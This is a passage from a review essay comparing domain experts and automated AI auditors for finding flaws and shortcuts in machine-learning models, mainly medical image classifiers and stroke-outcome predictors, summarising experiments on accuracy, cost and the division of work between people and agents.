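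Letting the agent choose its own experiments did not clearly help either. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't depend on expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A grouping of components scores well if swaps within a group change the output less than swaps between groups. The experts' groupings beat the agent's average on all five tasks tested. On the Mary-and-John circuit, for example, the experts scored 0.21, the agent averaged 0.03, and random groupings scored −0.28. The agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five tasks.

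An agent could likewise report chest drains from memory, so a test of discovery needs a shortcut that nobody has published.

### People who interpret a program's findings

Other experiments combine people with programs. A person can look at the groups of errors that Domino finds and say what each group has in common, instead of relying on captions written by a program. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right, using a model that detects everyday objects such as trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images and described where they thought the model did badly.

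The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| How the program chose the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

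Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was not statistically significant. Overall, only 51% of the descriptions were correct, so a developer acting on all of them would have wasted about half the effort.

Descriptions that fitted the images well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a group matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because these programs look for errors, so they may select the few failures from a kind of image that the model usually handles well. For example, a student who sees a set of failures on broccoli and pizza can describe those images perfectly but wrongly conclude that the model generally fails on images of broccoli and pizza.

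People also disagreed about how to describe the groups of errors. Three students described each group from the two programs. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A domain expert might be more consistent, but one person's description of a group is evidently not enough.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, an iterative tool in which the person steers the search for bugs instead of interpreting the results.

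1. The user describes a kind of image, such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion.
2. The user marks a few of the model's answers as right or wrong.
3. The program looks for more pictures that fit the description and resemble the failures.
4. When the user has found enough failures, a language model suggests related descriptions to try.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field used the tool for 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a plain search tool, and 12 found at least two distinct bugs, compared with one using the plain search. For example, they found that a leading image classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen worktop.

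Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision to Domino running on its own, with a program writing its captions. They collected new images that fit each description and measured how often two classifiers failed on them.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 (stronger) | ResNet-50 (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| The object's name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
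| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The comparison even leaves out Domino's nonsensical captions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal", which made up 62% of the captions from the first method and 33% from the second. But the human contribution explains only part of the difference. AdaVision could search billions of pictures, while Domino had only the errors in a standard test set, where a very accurate model makes few. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six objects.

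Further training on images from the sessions at least partly fixed the bugs, raising the stronger model's accuracy on new images of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary pictures of the objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half the gain came from the users' findings.

None of these users was a domain expert, but recognising a microwave doesn't require expertise. Gao and colleagues doubt that their picture collection would suit biomedical images, so a radiologist would need a large collection of X-rays to search in the same way.

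### A clinical audit without clinicians

The most relevant test of an automated auditor is recent. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die, or would die or become dependent on others. They made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three kinds of fault:

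- The model underestimates the risk for a subgroup of patients. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 27%.
- A known risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, has its effect reversed.
- The risk jumps suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke began.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each. It could get a model's predictions for invented patients but could not inspect the model's internals. It was not told about planted flaws, but it was asked to look for problems in three categories that matched the three kinds of planted flaw. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

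The automated auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass, such as a step that changed the odds by about 16% when the threshold was 28%. Fifteen percent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model at all. There were roughly 11 checkable reports per audit, so a hospital that received an audit would have to look for the real flaw in a long list.

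An ordinary script found the flaw in all 24 copies, but it had advantages over the language model. Liu and Yang built the script to search for the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had no list and had to devise its own search. If an auditor knows what kind of fault to look for, a simple program may be enough.

Unlike most tests of automated auditors, the study had clean models, hidden identities and scoring rules fixed in advance. But it did not include a group of stroke physicians auditing the same 32 models with the same tool.

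### Breadth, cost and repeatability

Automated auditors can examine more than experts can. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with a newer model, and describing 100 neurons cost about $65 in one network and $116 in another, including second attempts for the 10 or 20 neurons that got no description on the first run. The agent in the forum report cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

At those prices, explaining all 12,288 features of the sparse autoencoder in the chest X-ray audit would cost roughly $5,000 to $21,000. A radiologist who spent five minutes on each feature would need more than a thousand hours, so in practice experts see only the features that a program has already selected.

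A program can also keep a complete record of its tests. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which tests each hypothesis about a feature on 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched texts that should not, and logs every prompt and result. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on 1,600 features with one language model, and a revised explanation beat the first attempt for 64% of them. With two stronger models and fewer features, the figure was about 80%. The system judged the explanations by its own measures, so these figures may have the same weakness as the scores in the forum report.

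A complete record makes an audit easy to check, but a second run may still give a different answer. Haklay and colleagues found substantial differences between runs of the same agent. A program can easily repeat an audit, though, and a finding that recurs in several runs deserves more confidence.

### Can a program supply the expert's judgement?

The case for experts is that somebody has to decide which cues are legitimate. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that automatically flag unusual behaviour in medical-image models. This behaviour may be a shortcut or a valid response to a rare sign of disease, and the review concludes that telling the two apart often requires a domain expert.

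Language models have weakened this argument. In the X-ray audit by Fel and colleagues, a language model recognised without any drain labels that a tube is not evidence of a collapsed lung. In the stroke audit, an auditor had to know whether a risk factor raises or lowers the risk of stroke to report that a model had it backwards. GPT-6 Astra missed only three flaws in total, so if eight models had a reversed risk factor, as the design suggests, it caught the reversal in at least 21 of 24 audits.

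Both results concern textbook knowledge, and the instructions for the X-ray audit had hinted at the answer. The language model did worse when it had to go beyond standard knowledge. Liu and Yang also asked it to list relationships in the models that a physician would not expect. It listed 601 in the clean models, and only 11% of them held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs. A standard statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. After Liu and Yang filtered both lists against the training data, the two did about equally well (33% and 30%). No one tested whether a physician would have chosen better from the same list.

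Experts may also know things that no dataset records. Suppose a hospital uses an old portable scanner only for patients too ill to leave the ward. A classifier could learn to associate the scanner's faint noise with serious disease, and neither the images nor the medical literature would reveal why. This is a sensible argument for involving that hospital's staff, more than radiologists in general, but the experiments so far have not tested it.

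Experts also do not always reach a clear verdict. The dermatologists who audited melanoma classifiers considered some cues debatable, such as hair on the surrounding skin. Neither a physician nor a language model can tell from a cue alone whether the classifier uses it.

### Dividing the work

Experts and automated auditors could be more useful together than either is alone. A program could test thousands of candidate cues and discard those with little or no effect on the model, and an expert could then judge the rest. In the stroke audit, a check for such effects rejected 60% of the reports it could test.

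Experts can work with an automated auditor only if they understand its output. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. Five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of features in a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations. The 30 features came from the 60 most interpretable, so ordinary features would probably be harder to predict. A complete description of a model may also be too long to read. GPT-6 Astra's summaries of the stroke models were very accurate, but typically had 128 terms.

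In January 2026, Barez proposed a more ambitious division of labor in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. A general practitioner who doubts a model's diagnosis would not have to learn how the model works to correct it. The doctor would ask why the model made the diagnosis, and the system would explain in medical terms what happened inside the model, for instance that it linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at that age. If the doctor replied that the assumption doesn't hold for this patient's group, an agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the components responsible, compare several ways of changing them, make the change permanent and check for side effects.

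Barez calls this a research agenda, not a finished system, and reports no results. The agenda proposes judging explanations by whether they help an expert notice that something is wrong, which is a good standard. The proposal to make corrections permanent seems riskier. In one example, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and a model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats jet lag as the more reasonable diagnosis and has the system adjust the model accordingly. But jet lag doesn't normally cause those symptoms, and after a long flight they can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. A permanent change based on one person's objection could therefore make the model more dangerous. Like any other hypothesis, the correction would need to be tested on many patients and by more than one expert.

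There is some experimental evidence on sharing the work, though it concerns generative AI, not classifiers. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke a shopping chatbot into harmful or misleading answers, with and without help from AI agents. The researchers divided the work as follows.

| Activity | AI agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Suggests messages to try | Chooses, edits or ignores them |
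| Inspect | None | Reads the answer and decides what to do next |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures | Confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | Drafts the report | Revises and submits it |
| Combine reports | Groups the findings | None |
| Review | None | Decides which findings matter |

With the agents' help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. But the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next. People also often accepted the failures the agents flagged and the reports they drafted with little change, so the agents made much of the judgement that was formally left to people.

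The same could easily happen to a radiologist who receives a list of cues already marked "spurious", given how readily clinicians followed a biased model's diagnoses. One precaution is to hide the program's verdict until the expert has recorded their own, as Kim, Lee and colleagues recommended for explanations of SAE features. This would also show how often the two disagree. If they rarely do, the expert's time may be better spent elsewhere. In the CBDebug experiments, feedback from an old language model repaired classifiers about as well as feedback from students, but the students were judging beaches and forests rather than X-rays.
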